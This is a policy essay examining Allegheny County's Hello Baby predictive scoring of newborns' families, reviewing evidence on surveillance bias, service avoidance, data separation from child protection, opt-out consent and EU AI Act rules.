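Drake, Jonson-Reid and Kim (2017), in *Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment*, tested a claim that receiving services inflates reports by 50% or more. They traced the figure to a 2005 review that relied on two small trials. In one of those trials, child protective services received reports on 5 of 67 visited children and 1 of 44 unvisited children, and three of the five reports arose from the home visitor's own concerns. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

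Drake and colleagues used federal records on 825,763 children in 44 states who were born around 2005 and were first reported to child protection in their first seven years. They followed each child for three years and noted who made any further reports. In 35 of the states, the records also showed whether the family had received services after the first report.

If services raised the number of reports by half, there would be 150 reports for every 100 without services, and service workers would have to make at least 50 of the 150, or a third. But of the children reported again within three years, 8.2% had further reports only from mental health or social service workers. This figure excludes children whom somebody else, such as a neighbour, also reported, because CPS would have heard about them anyway.

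They then estimated the effect by comparing children whose families got services with children whose families didn't. Among children with a further report, service workers were the only reporters for 9.04% of served children and 7.37% of unserved children. So of every 100 served children with a further report, 90.96 had a report from someone else. If service workers had been the only reporters for 7.37% of served children, those 90.96 would have made up the other 92.63%, and the total would have been 90.96 ÷ 0.9263, or 98.2. By this estimate, services raised the number of re-reported children from 98.2 to 100, an increase of 1.84%. The same calculation three months after the first report gives 4.54%.

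This is good evidence against a 50% effect among children already known to CPS. It is much weaker evidence about mothers nobody has reported, because a visitor's call could be their first contact with CPS. DHS particularly wanted Hello Baby to reach these mothers. Drake and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply directly only to later reports, and they couldn't separate home visiting from other services.

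Served children were more likely than unserved children to have a further report from anyone (37.55% against 29.81%). The researchers think this is because agencies gave services to the families at highest risk. That is plausible, and the share of children whose only reporters were professionals of any kind was almost the same in both groups, but the study didn't measure the families' risk.

*Lifetime rates and types of subsequent child protection system contact* found that, among children with a known source for both a first report and a later one, 94% had a later report from a different source, such as a teacher after a doctor. One overzealous reporter is therefore unlikely to account for most repeat reports. The finding doesn't rule out indirect surveillance, in which one service leads a family to the next.

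An earlier study by Chaffin and Bard, which Drake and colleagues summarise, is a better match for Hello Baby. It compared 9,514 families in a statewide nurse-visiting programme with 9,507 similar families and attributed at most 6% of the reports on visited families to surveillance.

### Visited families and similar families without visits

A newer study, *Home Visiting and Child Welfare Involvement* (Doe, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), found a larger effect. It examined a programme in one large state that enrols first-time mothers during pregnancy and visits them until the child turns two. The study matched 8,796 mothers who had at least one visit with 8,796 who had none. The mothers in each pair were alike in race, age group, education, marital status, county, local poverty, and use of Medicaid and WIC.

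| By the child's second birthday | Visited | Not visited | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS investigated the family | 12.3% | 10.1% | 1.25 (p < 0.001) |
| First investigation substantiated, among investigated families | 33.8% | 39.1% | 0.79 (p = 0.016) |
| Any substantiated investigation, among all families | 5.1% | 4.8% | 1.10 (p = 0.186) |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of an investigation were 12.3 ÷ 87.7, or 0.140, for visited families and 10.1 ÷ 89.9, or 0.112, for the others. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or 1.25. The published odds ratios also adjust for small remaining differences between the groups.

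CPS investigated 1,085 visited families and 890 unvisited families, a difference of 195. If the extra investigations had found maltreatment as often as investigations of unvisited families did (47.1%), the visited group would have had about 92 more families with a substantiated finding. It had only about 37 more, a difference that could be due to chance.

Critics can cite these results because one extra family was investigated for every 45 visited, and most of the extra investigations ended without a finding. Doe and colleagues think surveillance is the most likely explanation, and note that an investigation can be traumatic even if CPS substantiates nothing.

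Supporters can cite the same results because visited families were no more likely to have a substantiated finding. Some of the extra investigations may also have helped children. More than a quarter of American children in unsubstantiated cases get services afterwards, and a visitor may notice real danger that others would miss. Doe and colleagues cite a New York study in which CPS was more likely to have investigated mothers who admitted to serious maltreatment if they were in a home-visiting programme than if they were in the control group.

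It's unclear whether the visits caused the extra investigations, because mothers who accept visits may differ from those who don't in ways that birth records don't show. For example, a mother with depression or a violent partner may be more likely to sign up, and CPS might have investigated her family anyway. Doe and colleagues couldn't rule this out, and their data don't show who made the reports.

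Injury data suggest that existing differences between families who get help and those who don't can skew comparisons of their outcomes. *A Mixed Methods Evaluation of Early Childhood Abuse Prevention* (Matone, Kellom and colleagues, 2018) found more abuse-related injuries among children in three home-visiting programmes than among similar children outside them. A visitor might persuade a mother to see a doctor about a minor injury. But a child with a fracture or crush injury is likely to get medical care with or without a visitor, so the visited families were probably at higher risk from the start.

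On the other hand, higher risk alone would not explain the results in Doe and colleagues' study. If visited families were at higher risk, CPS should have substantiated a larger share of its investigations of them, but it substantiated a smaller share. For higher risk to be part of the explanation, the visits must also have made some homes safer or led to reports about less serious problems.

Holland, Esserman and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment Reporting During Home Visiting Program Involvement*, tried to get around the problem by looking at what happened when visits stopped. They compared 4,015 visited families in Connecticut with 15,870 similar ones, measuring how the number of investigated reports changed between a family's last six months in the programme and the following six months. They concluded that surveillance accounted for 25.6% of investigated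 reports on visited families. If so, surveillance raised the number of these reports by 34% (25.6 ÷ 74.4).

Home visitors made only about 10% of the reports on a sample of these families, so much of the effect probably came through other professionals. Another possible explanation is that some mothers leave a programme because of an investigation, especially if they blame the visitor. Investigations would then cluster just before families left, even if the visits had caused none of them.

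Reports can also rise while harm falls. According to CrimeSolutions' *Nurturing Families Network (NFN) Home Visiting Program*, a review of Connecticut's statewide programme, participating families had fewer substantiated cases than a comparison group, but no fewer placements in foster care.

Random assignment avoids the bias that arises when families who sign up differ from those who don't. In the first Durham trial, Goodman and colleagues found fewer investigations among families offered nurse visits, so any surveillance effect was probably smaller than the benefit of the visits. But those families had one to three visits, and a Priority family in Hello Baby can have a social worker for three years, so the surveillance effect could be larger there. Investigations have fallen since Hello Baby began, but this is similarly reassuring only if the programme caused the fall.

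### Mothers who keep quiet

Fear of a report can also stop a mother from accepting help, or from telling a visitor the truth. CPS records don't show when this happens.

The sociologist Kelley Fong has interviewed low-income mothers in Providence, Rhode Island, to study their fear of being reported. *Concealment and Constraint* (Fong, 2019) describes mothers who kept using clinics, schools and social services but hid their difficulties from staff who might report them. A programme could therefore have high enrolment while its staff still know little about what families need. In a later article, based on 74 interviews according to Georgia Tech, Fong found that mothers were also reluctant to report other families, even when they suspected abuse or neglect.

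Some mothers assume that agencies are already watching them. *Surveillance of Mothers Living in Poverty* (Merritt and Fong, 2024) quotes a mother on food stamps who thinks she is "already on your radar" because agencies look at poor people.

Fong writes in the Council on Contemporary Families' *The Tool We Have* that professionals start about two-thirds of reports, often hoping that CPS will get the family some help. Hello Baby might reduce reports made for this reason, because a visitor who can offer diapers or a rent payment has less reason to call CPS. Even when CPS confirms nothing, an investigation can leave a mother afraid and harder to help later. *What's the Role of Child Protective Services?* (2020), a press release about Fong's research in Connecticut, describes a mother who hid possible postpartum depression from health staff after somebody had reported her.

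Allegheny County DHS acknowledges that new mothers with complex needs often hesitate to ask for help, especially if they think it could bring in child welfare. It gives the example of Charece Lyons, a Hello Baby social worker. When she had a daughter 29 years earlier, Healthy Start offered her help, but she accepted only its help signing up for WIC because "I didn't trust them."

DHS also reports that no family has objected to the outreach, and that the evaluators found clients uniformly felt safe asking for help. This is reassuring about the families who enrolled. But most families in the top two tiers did not enrol, and a frightened mother is more likely to ignore five messages than to complain about them. From 2017 onwards, DHS had also asked families how comfortable they were with this use of data, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Community Engagement* (2020). One group it asked was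 families who had already used prevention services, who are among the least likely to avoid those services.

The best survey evidence on how parents feel about governments combining their records comes from *Data linkage for early intervention in the UK* (Edwards, Gillies and Gorin, 2021), which reports a nationally representative survey of 843 parents. More than 80% accepted the general idea of combining families' records to identify those who might need support or to prevent abuse, but only about half trusted children's social workers or early years services to do it. Among Black parents, trust was below 50% for every service, falling to 28% for the police and criminal justice services and 24% for immigration services.

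| Share who agreed that | Black parents | Lone parents | Parents aged 18 to 29 | Households of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined records are not always accurate | 79% | 63% | 57% | 62% |
| Joining records leads to discrimination against some families | 57% | 52% | 60% | – |
| Joining records can put families off services they need | 62% | 52% | – | 54% |
| Approximate number of parents in the survey | 42 | 93 | 101 | 202 |

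A dash in the table means Edwards and colleagues give no figure. The groups are small. The 62% for Black parents is based on about 42 people, so its margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points. Still, the parents most worried about linked records belong to groups that scoring is more likely to flag.

In *Red flags!*, a later paper from the same project, fewer than 35% of the parents surveyed were confident that they would not avoid a service that joined up information about their family. Many of the others may have been unsure. The researchers also interviewed 23 parents who had used family services. Five mothers had avoided a service because they expected staff to share and misread their information. Two of them had held back from going to hospital, and another had gone without mental health support. The interviewed parents were not typical, as about half had been through a child protection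 referral.

American parents might react differently, because Hello Baby lets parents opt out, whereas British councils often combine records without asking them. But Edwards and colleagues warn that publicising the benefits of linked data could reassure better-off parents while driving disadvantaged ones further away. A county that explained its scoring more openly might therefore put off some of the mothers it most wanted to reach.

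### Whether a wrong offer does no harm

The evidence supports the view that mistakenly offering a family help does much less harm than mistakenly investigating it, but it doesn't show that the offer is harmless. Suppose 100 wrongly flagged families accept visits, and CPS would have investigated 30 of them anyway. If visits raise investigations by 1.84%, as Drake and colleagues' estimate implies, fewer than one extra family faces an investigation. With Holland and colleagues' figure of 34%, about 10 extra families do. Investigating all 100 would add 70.

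Even at the higher estimate of 10 extra investigations per 100 wrongly flagged families, offering help would still be justified if the help works. Assuming that losing a child harms a family 20 times as much as an investigation does, and that precision matches that of Hello Baby's wider top tier (12% to 18%), the offer would do more good than harm if it prevented between about 2% and 4% of the removals that would otherwise happen among the families who accept. That is a small reduction, but the evaluation of Hello Baby did not find a drop in removals. If the help prevents none, its other benefits would have to justify the offer.

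Avoidance is harder to weigh because it can affect mothers who never get an offer. DHS scores most of the county's 13,000 births a year. If 1% of those mothers hid a problem from a nurse because of the scoring, that would be about 130 a year, almost as many as the roughly 153 Priority families who use the programme's services. Nobody has measured the share, which may be tiny now if few parents know about the scoring.

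Much of the surveillance risk comes from home visiting itself. It would remain if a county visited every newborn without scoring anyone, because nurses are mandated reporters too. Scoring adds to the risk by sending visitors to the families where there is the most to report, and searching family records may frighten mothers who would have accepted a visit offered to everyone. Cash payments such as Rx Kids avoid most of the problem because nobody has to visit the home.

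### A trial that traces the reports

A randomised trial that recorded who made each report could show whether visits lead to more reports. A county would offer its most intensive help to a random half of eligible families and count every report on both halves for several years, including reports on families who declined the help. It would also record what CPS decided about each report and whether the reporter worked for the programme, for a service the programme had recommended, or for neither.

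Critics would be right if programme staff reported many families whom nobody else reported and CPS substantiated few of those reports. If CPS substantiated them as often as other reports, staff would be finding children who needed protection. If reports from everyone else fell by more than the number staff added, families offered help would face less scrutiny overall.

One county is too small to learn much from total reports, so it matters who made them. Suppose CPS would investigate 40% of Priority families without the offer, a third of those offered help enrol, and visits raise investigations among them by 22%, the difference in Doe and colleagues' study. The two halves of the trial would then differ by only about 3 percentage points. To have a good chance of detecting that, the trial would need nearly 10,000 families, or more than seven years of Allegheny County's top tier. A difference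 in reports by the programme's own staff would be much easier to detect, because families not offered help would have almost none. The county could publish the number of reports by programme staff now, without a trial.

Official records can be used to follow participants after a trial. *Nurse-led home-visitation programme for first-time mothers in reducing maltreatment* reports doing this for an English trial of nurse visits, but notes that the records may lack detail about the children who were referred. Before starting a trial, a county would need to arrange for records of who made each report.

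This trial would not measure avoidance, because the county would score both halves. To measure avoidance, the county could introduce the scoring at some hospitals before others, in random order, and tell mothers about it clearly. It could then compare how many mothers at each hospital came to check-ups, signed up for WIC or told a nurse that they were depressed.

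## Whether scores made for help can be kept out of child protection

Some mothers hide their problems because they expect one office to share them with another. To reassure them, DHS has promised that investigators will never use a family's Hello Baby score. Whether that promise can last depends on who keeps the scores, who can look up which families are getting help, and what would stop later officials from changing the rules.

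Veale (2019), in *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families*, examined these questions for the county when it still planned to help only 240 families a year from a single hospital. Veale worried mainly about function creep, where the data, software and expertise built up for one task remain in place and later officials can use them in ways nobody agreed to at the start. Veale made 20 recommendations, mostly about openness, fairness and upkeep, and DHS answered each in September 2020. Six of the recommendations concern keeping help separate from investigation.

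### The pledge

Veale recommended that Allegheny County pledge to use the model only for voluntary help, and never to start an investigation or directly inform the use of coercive powers. DHS agreed, and in its 2020 FAQ it told parents that child welfare staff would never have access to the algorithm's output or use it for any child welfare purpose.

But a promise by today's officials doesn't bind their successors, so Veale also recommended looking for a way to make the pledge binding, perhaps through a contract or a formal declaration. Veale isn't an American lawyer and left the legal form open, but suggested that the pledge should be as binding as possible, that outsiders should be able to challenge the county over it, that the county should have to announce any change, and that the core text should be public.

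The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (DHS) wrote in the FAQ that it "commits to this recommendation" and pledged to use the model only for voluntary services "as described here and updated over time". The pledge is public but gives parents no way to enforce it, and DHS can change it by updating the document. DHS didn't repeat the commitment in its formal reply to Veale. It wrote that the new Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms would examine such issues and inform the county's guidelines.

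The Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms had no power to make anything binding, as its chair, the former US attorney David Hickton, said eight months before DHS replied (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2020). When it finished its work in 2022, it made seven recommendations to local governments, including involving the public early, getting outside reviews of riskier systems, and listing every system on a public website. None was a binding limit on what a system may be used for. The task force chose not to assess individual systems and mentioned Hello Baby only in passing.

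It did warn about "mission creep", because "once an agency has a capability, it is hard not to use it", and it wanted agencies to disclose new uses. Disclosure would at least give critics a chance to object. The City of Pittsburgh told PublicSource that it found the recommendations helpful, but Hello Baby is a county programme. Allegheny County DHS's web page listing the programme's documents, last updated in September 2023, contains no binding pledge.

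DHS has changed the programme since 2020 by doubling the top tier and adding a second version of the model. Both changes extended help, so neither broke the promise. But DHS could make them on its own authority, and nothing it has published would require it to get anyone else's approval to change the programme's purpose.

### Deleting a score that anyone can recalculate

Veale recommended that the software replace any score too low to qualify for services with the word "Ineligible", and that the county delete scores once it had no further use for them. Any scores it had to keep should be as coarse as possible, for example a marker that a family is a priority to contact again instead of a 15 or a 20. Veale allowed an exception for research copies, as long as the county kept them apart from the working system.

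The county has made conflicting statements about what it stores. In the FAQ, DHS told parents that it would not keep the information "either electronically or in hard copy". In its reply to Veale, DHS first wrote that scores would not be "shared or retained", but on the next page it wrote that, for every client it scores, it would permanently keep the research databases in which its analysts calculate the scores. If DHS has kept to this plan, these databases now cover tens of thousands of births, most of them in families who scored too low for anyone to contact.

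DHS has a good reason to keep old scores, since analysts need them to check whether the model ranked the births of 2021 correctly. This storage probably fits Veale's exception for research, but the FAQ gives parents a different impression. Veale also pointed out that deleting the scores would make it easier for the county to answer the fear of a "black mark" on a family's file.

Deleting scores would offer less protection than it seems to, because the model always produces the same score from the same records. The county keeps the records because its agencies use them, and it should keep a copy of the model so that auditors can check it. Anyone with both could "trivially" recalculate a deleted score, as Veale warned. Destroying the model would prevent this, but outsiders could then never check how it had treated people.

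Investigators also need the Hello Baby score less than the promise implies, because the hotline tool calculates its own score from the same data warehouse when somebody reports a family. That score also predicts removal, and the county investigates by default at the highest scores. A family that ranks near the top on one model probably ranks high on the other, so keeping the Hello Baby score away from the hotline does little for families who have been reported.

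The promise matters far more to families whom nobody has reported. Without it, the county could send an investigator to a home because of a birth score alone, the use Tolley thought New Zealanders would never accept.

### What a caseworker can see

Even if no score is stored, the service a family receives reveals roughly what its score was. Veale warned about this in 2019, and added that some families might refuse help to avoid revealing their score. DHS conceded in its reply that a caseworker "may infer a family's level of risk" from its participation in certain services, but argued that the problem is reduced because families can also enter the programme in other ways.

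Families who enter Priority through other routes don't lower the group's average risk of removal by much. If a third of Priority families came through other routes and had the county's average risk, 1.8%, and the rest had a risk of 15%, the average among Priority families would still be 10.6%, nearly six times the county's. The 15% figure is the middle of the range for the top tier. Since 2023, DHS has also scored the families whom hospitals refer, so a hospital referral no longer means that the model wasn't used.

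Records of the offer also identify high-scoring families. DHS told Veale that Synergy, the software used to track services, would hold only families with a score of 15 or higher. Allegheny County's *Hello Baby Implementation Guide* (2022) advised Family Center directors to use the child's birthdate and "critical tags" in Synergy to recognise Hello Baby referrals.

The programme staff's knowledge of a family is more useful to an investigator than a score. The Allegheny County DHS policy on families involved in both systems protects that knowledge when Hello Baby staff make the first approach, since they may contact a family's caseworker only after the family has agreed and signed a release. But if somebody reports a family in the Priority tier, child welfare staff find its Hello Baby involvement in ClientView, the county's record viewer, and contact the Hello Baby team for information about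 the family's needs and the allegation.

The policy doesn't mention a signed release for that second kind of contact. It lets a family decline to have the two teams work together, but doesn't specify whether this applies during an investigation. It also has child welfare staff join Hello Baby's case consultations for every family they are involved with, which could be roughly 260 families a year based on DHS's 40% estimate for the original top tier.

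Even if the county keeps its promise that child welfare staff will never see the score, a caseworker can learn from a navigator that a mother has started drinking again. Sharing this may protect a child, and the navigator may also speak up for the mother. But a parent who has read only that child welfare staff will never see "that information" might reasonably expect her conversations with the navigator to be private too.

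### The new records that help creates

Veale also recommended that the county monitor how much extra data about the chosen families results from scoring and targeting, and act if those families come under disproportionate surveillance. DHS called this a valid concern about any prevention service. It was considering remedies, such as leaving records of prevention services out of its data, and expected the task force to examine the issue. The task force discussed feedback loops, mainly in policing, but none of its seven recommendations covers records that prevention services create.

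DHS also cited the study by Drake and colleagues as evidence that any surveillance effect is trivial. That study counted reports to child protection, but a family can acquire many other records without being reported. According to the task force, the hotline tool drew on behavioural health records as well as child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and birth records. Suppose a navigator persuades a mother to get publicly funded treatment for depression. If somebody reports her later, the clinic's records of that treatment could enter the calculation, even if Hello Baby's own records are left out.

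The county could cheaply get a rough estimate of how much data the more intensive offer creates. Families scoring 18 and 19 are similar, but only those scoring 19 get a call about Priority services, so DHS could compare how many new records each group acquires over the next three years.

### Organisational ties

The county's Hello Baby page describes the programme as "unaffiliated with child protective services". DHS told Daro the same thing and concluded that there was "no reason to link the two". This is a fair description of Healthy Start, an outside organisation whose staff don't investigate anyone, but a poor description of how the programme is managed and funded.

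A manager at Allegheny County DHS oversees Hello Baby, while another division of DHS investigates families. NCCPR (2022) points out that both divisions answer to Erin Dalton. DHS applied to the Children's Bureau, the federal child welfare office, for the programme's first grant. The county now includes Hello Baby in the budget plan it submits to Pennsylvania's Office of Children, Youth and Families, alongside requests for foster care and shelter places. In that plan, DHS describes the programme as serving families "at highest risk of future child welfare involvement", wording that Hello Baby's outreach workers avoid with parents.

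DHS plans to have Hello Baby and its child welfare office share more staff. From the 2026–27 financial year, its housing specialists, who already help Hello Baby families, would also take referrals from the child welfare office. That may be a sensible way to keep children out of foster care, but it means a Hello Baby mother's housing worker could also be working on child protection cases.

Running the help program and child protection in the same agency has benefits for parents. A navigator can quickly find out why a caseworker is worried, and child welfare money pays for help that might not otherwise exist. But the county can't claim the two are unconnected while relying on these benefits.

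### What caseworkers do when they see a score

If a birth score reached child protection staff, its effect would depend on whether they paid attention to it. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues studied this in Douglas County, Colorado, using transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports and decided which to investigate. Teams randomly assigned to use a risk score looked at it after an initial discussion and were supposed to consider it in their final decision.

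The scores were not significantly associated with caseworkers' decisions. Caseworkers called scores in the middle of the range "useless", and when a score contradicted their judgement, they usually explained it away. For example, they screened out one report with a score of 19 because the family's problems were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them.

The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider an unclear allegation of physical abuse. In the other, which involved alleged sexual abuse, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already handling an earlier report. Both changes were towards more intervention. The teams had only recently started using the tool and knew researchers were recording them, so more experienced users might behave differently.

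These results are only partly reassuring about Hello Baby, because the caseworkers did pay attention to extreme scores, and every family in the model's top tier has one. An investigator who learned that a family was in that tier would have the kind of information that caseworkers notice.

Another experiment found that a score did change decisions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score along with the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and had little effect for other children. It also reduced later maltreatment referrals, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

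This trial matters because a score can make a high-scoring family more likely to lose a child, so a leak from Hello Baby could seriously harm a family that had only accepted help. But if scores also help supervisors protect children, officials will have a defensible reason to share them. The pressure to share would be greatest after a death, when a director would have to explain why the county had ranked a baby in the top 5% at birth and told nobody who was investigating the family. New Zealand's officials faced a similar question before they had scored any newborns.

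### Data that moved from support to enforcement

Agencies have used records about children for enforcement. The Pittsburgh task force describes a case in Pasco County, Florida, which the *Tampa Bay Times* exposed in 2020. Without telling the children or their parents, the sheriff's office kept a list of children it thought could "fall into a life of crime". It drew on records that the school district and the state child welfare department had collected to teach and protect those children, and counted against them such things as a D or F grade or a history of being abused.

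Veale's example is from Britain, where a minister acknowledged in 2019 that the government had used the school census to enforce immigration law. Families had given the information to schools, and the Home Office wanted it for a purpose unrelated to education.

Neither case involved a score that an agency had calculated in order to offer help. In Pasco County, the sheriff's office made its own predictions from other agencies' data. Gladsaxe's model is closer, but the Danish government's plan to extend it collapsed before the municipality had put it into use. The task force does mention courts that used risk scores designed for pretrial detention decisions when sentencing people. That shows that a score can be used beyond its original purpose, though both uses were coercive.

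There is no documented case of a family's support score reaching a child abuse investigator. But few governments have ever calculated such scores, and a family would have trouble discovering a leak. In Pasco County, it took an investigation by journalists to uncover the data sharing.

### What each safeguard can prevent

The proposed safeguards deal with different dangers. The table ranks them by how much each could prevent on its own.

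| Safeguard | A caseworker wants the score | A caseworker wants to know what the navigator knows | Later officials want a new use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute that families can enforce | Forbids it | Can require the parent's consent | Requires a public vote |
| Separate agency | Blocks routine access | Blocks routine access | Requires two agencies to agree |
| Independent audit | Detects it | Detects it only if a rule forbids it | Exposes it afterwards |
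| No stored score | Blocks it until somebody recalculates | No effect | No effect |

Not storing the score is the weakest safeguard. It stops an idle search of the files and nothing more determined than that.

An independent audit goes further, because staff who expect auditors to read the access logs have a reason to stay out of the files. DHS has promised to audit who can see families' service levels, but it would be auditing itself. Even an outside auditor can only enforce existing rules. The county's official procedure is to look up a family's Hello Baby involvement after a report, so an auditor would not treat a caseworker's lookup as a violation.

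Moving the programme to a separate agency would stop the navigator's notes from appearing on the investigator's screen. But the model needs linked records about nearly every family, so the new agency would need its own copy of them or depend on DHS to run the model. Separation also isn't enough by itself. Data still passed between Florida's sheriff and schools, and between Britain's education and immigration authorities, even though they were separate bodies.

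A statute is the only one of the four that can bind future officials, and it can give a parent grounds to go to court. In Denmark, the law constrained Gladsaxe, which needed an exemption from data protection rules and never got one. An agency's own policy is weaker protection. Pittsburgh police used a state facial recognition system to identify somebody they charged after the racial justice protests of 2020, apparently disregarding a bureau policy not to use such software. Exceptions can also weaken a law. The city council then passed a bill regulating the technology, but exempted that same system.

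DHS could improve its policy without new legislation by requiring a signed release before a caseworker can see a family's Hello Baby involvement or question the navigator about it. It already requires the same release before a navigator can talk to a caseworker. The drawback is that some investigators wouldn't know that a family already had help, and might duplicate it or think the children were less safe than they were. A mother who wanted the investigator to know could sign the release. Navigators would still have to report abuse they saw.

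## Consent, opt-out and the law

A signed release would let a mother decide whether an investigator learns that she accepted help. She has less say earlier, when DHS searches her records and scores her family. Hello Baby's services are voluntary, but the county scores a family unless a parent opts out soon after the birth.

The county's own descriptions blur the difference between agreeing to services and agreeing to be scored. Allegheny County DHS tells parents in its FAQ that the programme is "truly voluntary from start to finish", but that answer covers only the services. The county scores most families before they choose whether to participate, yet its Hello Baby page says that each family "that chooses to participate" falls into a tier according to the model, which suggests that parents sign up first.

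### Opting out and opting in

The main argument for an opt-out is that the families with the most problems are the least likely to sign up. In its review of the research, DHS found that parents who struggle to meet basic needs have little time or energy and find it hard to reach services on their own. If the county scored only the parents who signed up, its list would probably resemble those of existing programmes, which mostly serve people who come forward.

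But a parent's silence is weak evidence of agreement. The postcard arrives when parents are short of sleep, and some will have moved. It goes to the mother, although the model also searches the records of the father named on the birth certificate. A father who lives elsewhere may never see the postcard.

A mother who reads the postcard may feel that opting out is risky, because she has to identify herself to the department that investigates parents. DHS promises in the FAQ that nobody will report a family simply for declining services, but it doesn't mention parents who opt out of the scoring. DHS could fix this by adding a sentence that extends the promise to them.

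The pressure to accept help is probably greatest on families who already have an open child welfare case. They can refuse Hello Baby like anyone else, but a parent whose caseworker is deciding what to recommend to a judge may not believe they can turn down help from the same department without hurting their case.

Parents who miss the postcard find out late, if at all. DHS's script for outreach calls has nothing about opting out, and DHS has calculated the score by the time of the call. If a parent asks to see the information behind it, staff explain how to get her service records online, but the script has no instructions for seeing the score itself. A mother who understood the system could still opt out before her next baby is born, because DHS runs the model again at each birth.

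An opt-out rate would help show how many parents object. DHS doesn't appear to have published one, although it promised in 2020 to release regular data about the model. Even a very low rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose that 80 of every 100 mothers would agree to the scoring if somebody explained it and 20 would object, but only 10 (8 who agree and 2 who object) ever act on a postcard. The table compares three ways of asking, and assumes that 90 of the 100 would answer a direct question in hospital.

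| Per 100 mothers | Scored | Scored, but would object | Not scored, but would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcard, with an opt-out | 98 | 18 | 0 |
| Postcard, with an opt-in | 8 | 0 | 72 |
| Direct question, scored only after a yes | 72 | 0 | 8 |

In this example, the county would see an opt-out rate of 2% even though a fifth of mothers object to the scoring. To find out how many object, it would have to ask a sample of mothers whether they remember the postcard and what they think of the scoring.

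The direct question does best in the table, and hospital staff already hand mothers a Hello Baby bag and could ask it then. There is some evidence that new parents say yes when asked. In the first Durham trial, 69% of families completed the nurse visits, so at least that many had agreed to them. But agreeing to a nurse's visit is different from agreeing to a search of court records. A mother may also find it harder to refuse a nurse at her bedside, who is a mandated reporter, than to opt out online at home, and the county's records would not show whether she agreed willingly or because she was nervous about refusing.

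### Gift cards and repeated calls

DHS offered parents who signed up at the hospital a $25 gift card and a chance to win one worth $150, according to Lysy. DHS had read in its research review that rewards such as money, food and gift certificates help programmes keep families enrolled.

A $25 card is unlikely to make a mother accept a service she fears, but it could matter a lot to one with no money for formula, who might sign without asking what the programme does with her information. The card also rewarded mothers for signing up before they had seen any of the services. Diapers are easier to defend because they are part of the help itself, and staff stressed to parents that it came with no strings attached.

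The county could avoid the problem by paying parents to answer, whether they say yes or no. At $25 for each of 13,000 births, this would cost about $325,000 a year.

Repeated contact puts a different kind of pressure on families. A worker who gets no reply can't tell whether the mother has a new phone number, hasn't had time, or has decided against the programme. A Priority provider quoted by Lysy kept trying to reach families who had been referred three months earlier and were evidently not interested, because it had to show its funder "that we have made every effort possible". A requirement like this gives staff a reason to keep calling people who have, in effect, refused.

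The outreach teams that took over in 2022 at least limit themselves to five attempts to reach a family. If the first were a text message that let a mother refuse with one word, many of the other four would be unnecessary.

Lysy's account for ACF rests on interviews with project leaders, partners and staff, so it is good evidence of how staff felt about pursuing families, but it can't show how the families felt.

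Lysy also reports that some of Hello Baby's partners had families sign consent forms before sharing their data with DHS, while others shared only data without names. So a mother might sign a form before a community group told the county she had visited, although nobody had asked her to sign one before the county searched her court records.

### The European Union

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent requires a clear positive act, so a public authority couldn't count an unanswered postcard as consent. Under one of the regulation's recitals, consent given to a public authority is also doubtful, because people may not feel free to refuse. A local council in the EU that wanted to score newborns' families would normally need a law allowing it to use their records for this purpose, and Gladsaxe never had one. Parents could object, much as they can in Allegheny County,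 but the council could go ahead if it showed compelling reasons.

The EU's AI Act has also banned "social scoring" since 2 February 2025. This means using an AI system to rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, where the rating leads to worse treatment for some of them. The ban applies only if that treatment is unjustified, out of proportion to what the people did, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. Because the ban covers only AI systems, a points list that officials wrote by hand would probably not be covered.

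The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, give the example of a public agency that profiles families to find children at risk, using parents' mental health, unemployment and behaviour in several other settings. The agency inspects the families its scores pick out and takes children away, even when the parents have only missed a few doctor's appointments or received traffic fines. The Commission lists this as disproportionate treatment, so the main fault is in what the agency does with the score. An agency that used the same score to offer a home visitor would not match the example.

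Scoring to offer help isn't exempt, though. The Commission says the ban may cover preferential treatment, such as employment support or priority for housing, because favouring some people means treating others less well. Another of its examples of banned scoring is a labour agency that scores unemployed people to decide who should get state support, using some data with no apparent connection to that purpose, such as marital status, chronic illness and addiction. Poland abandoned a similar system after it was found unconstitutional.

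Families with high risk scores can say the agency treated them unfairly when the scores lead to investigations, but when the scores lead to help, the families with a complaint are those who scored too low. In Allegheny County, for example, a mother with a score of 18 could object that she gets a call about a Family Center while a mother with a 19 is offered a social worker for up to three years.

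A European version of Hello Baby might well be legal, but the Commission would expect its operator to show that the score uses only lawfully collected data related to its purpose, and that any worse treatment is justified. The operator could easily justify using past reports to child protection, but would find it harder to justify using the mother's education and her months in public housing. A national law listing the records the model could use would make the operator's position much stronger.

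The ban might also give families some of the protection of the binding pledge that Veale proposed. According to the Commission, it can apply when one organisation produces a score and another uses it. Investigators who obtained a support service's score and treated families harshly because of it could be breaking the law, even if the service's own use was legal.

Nobody has yet tested these readings. The guidelines aren't binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no regulator has announced any action under the social-scoring ban.

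#### High-risk systems

The AI Act permits uses it classes as high-risk if operators manage the risks, check the quality of their data, keep people in charge of decisions and, in many cases, assess the effect on fundamental rights. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, these uses include systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services.

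A score that decides who can get help with rent fits that description fairly well, but one that decides whom to investigate does not, because an investigation isn't a benefit. A score used for investigations would be high-risk only under another heading, such as policing. On this reading, the high-risk rules cover scoring for help more clearly than scoring for investigation, which is the opposite of what most people in the dispute would want.

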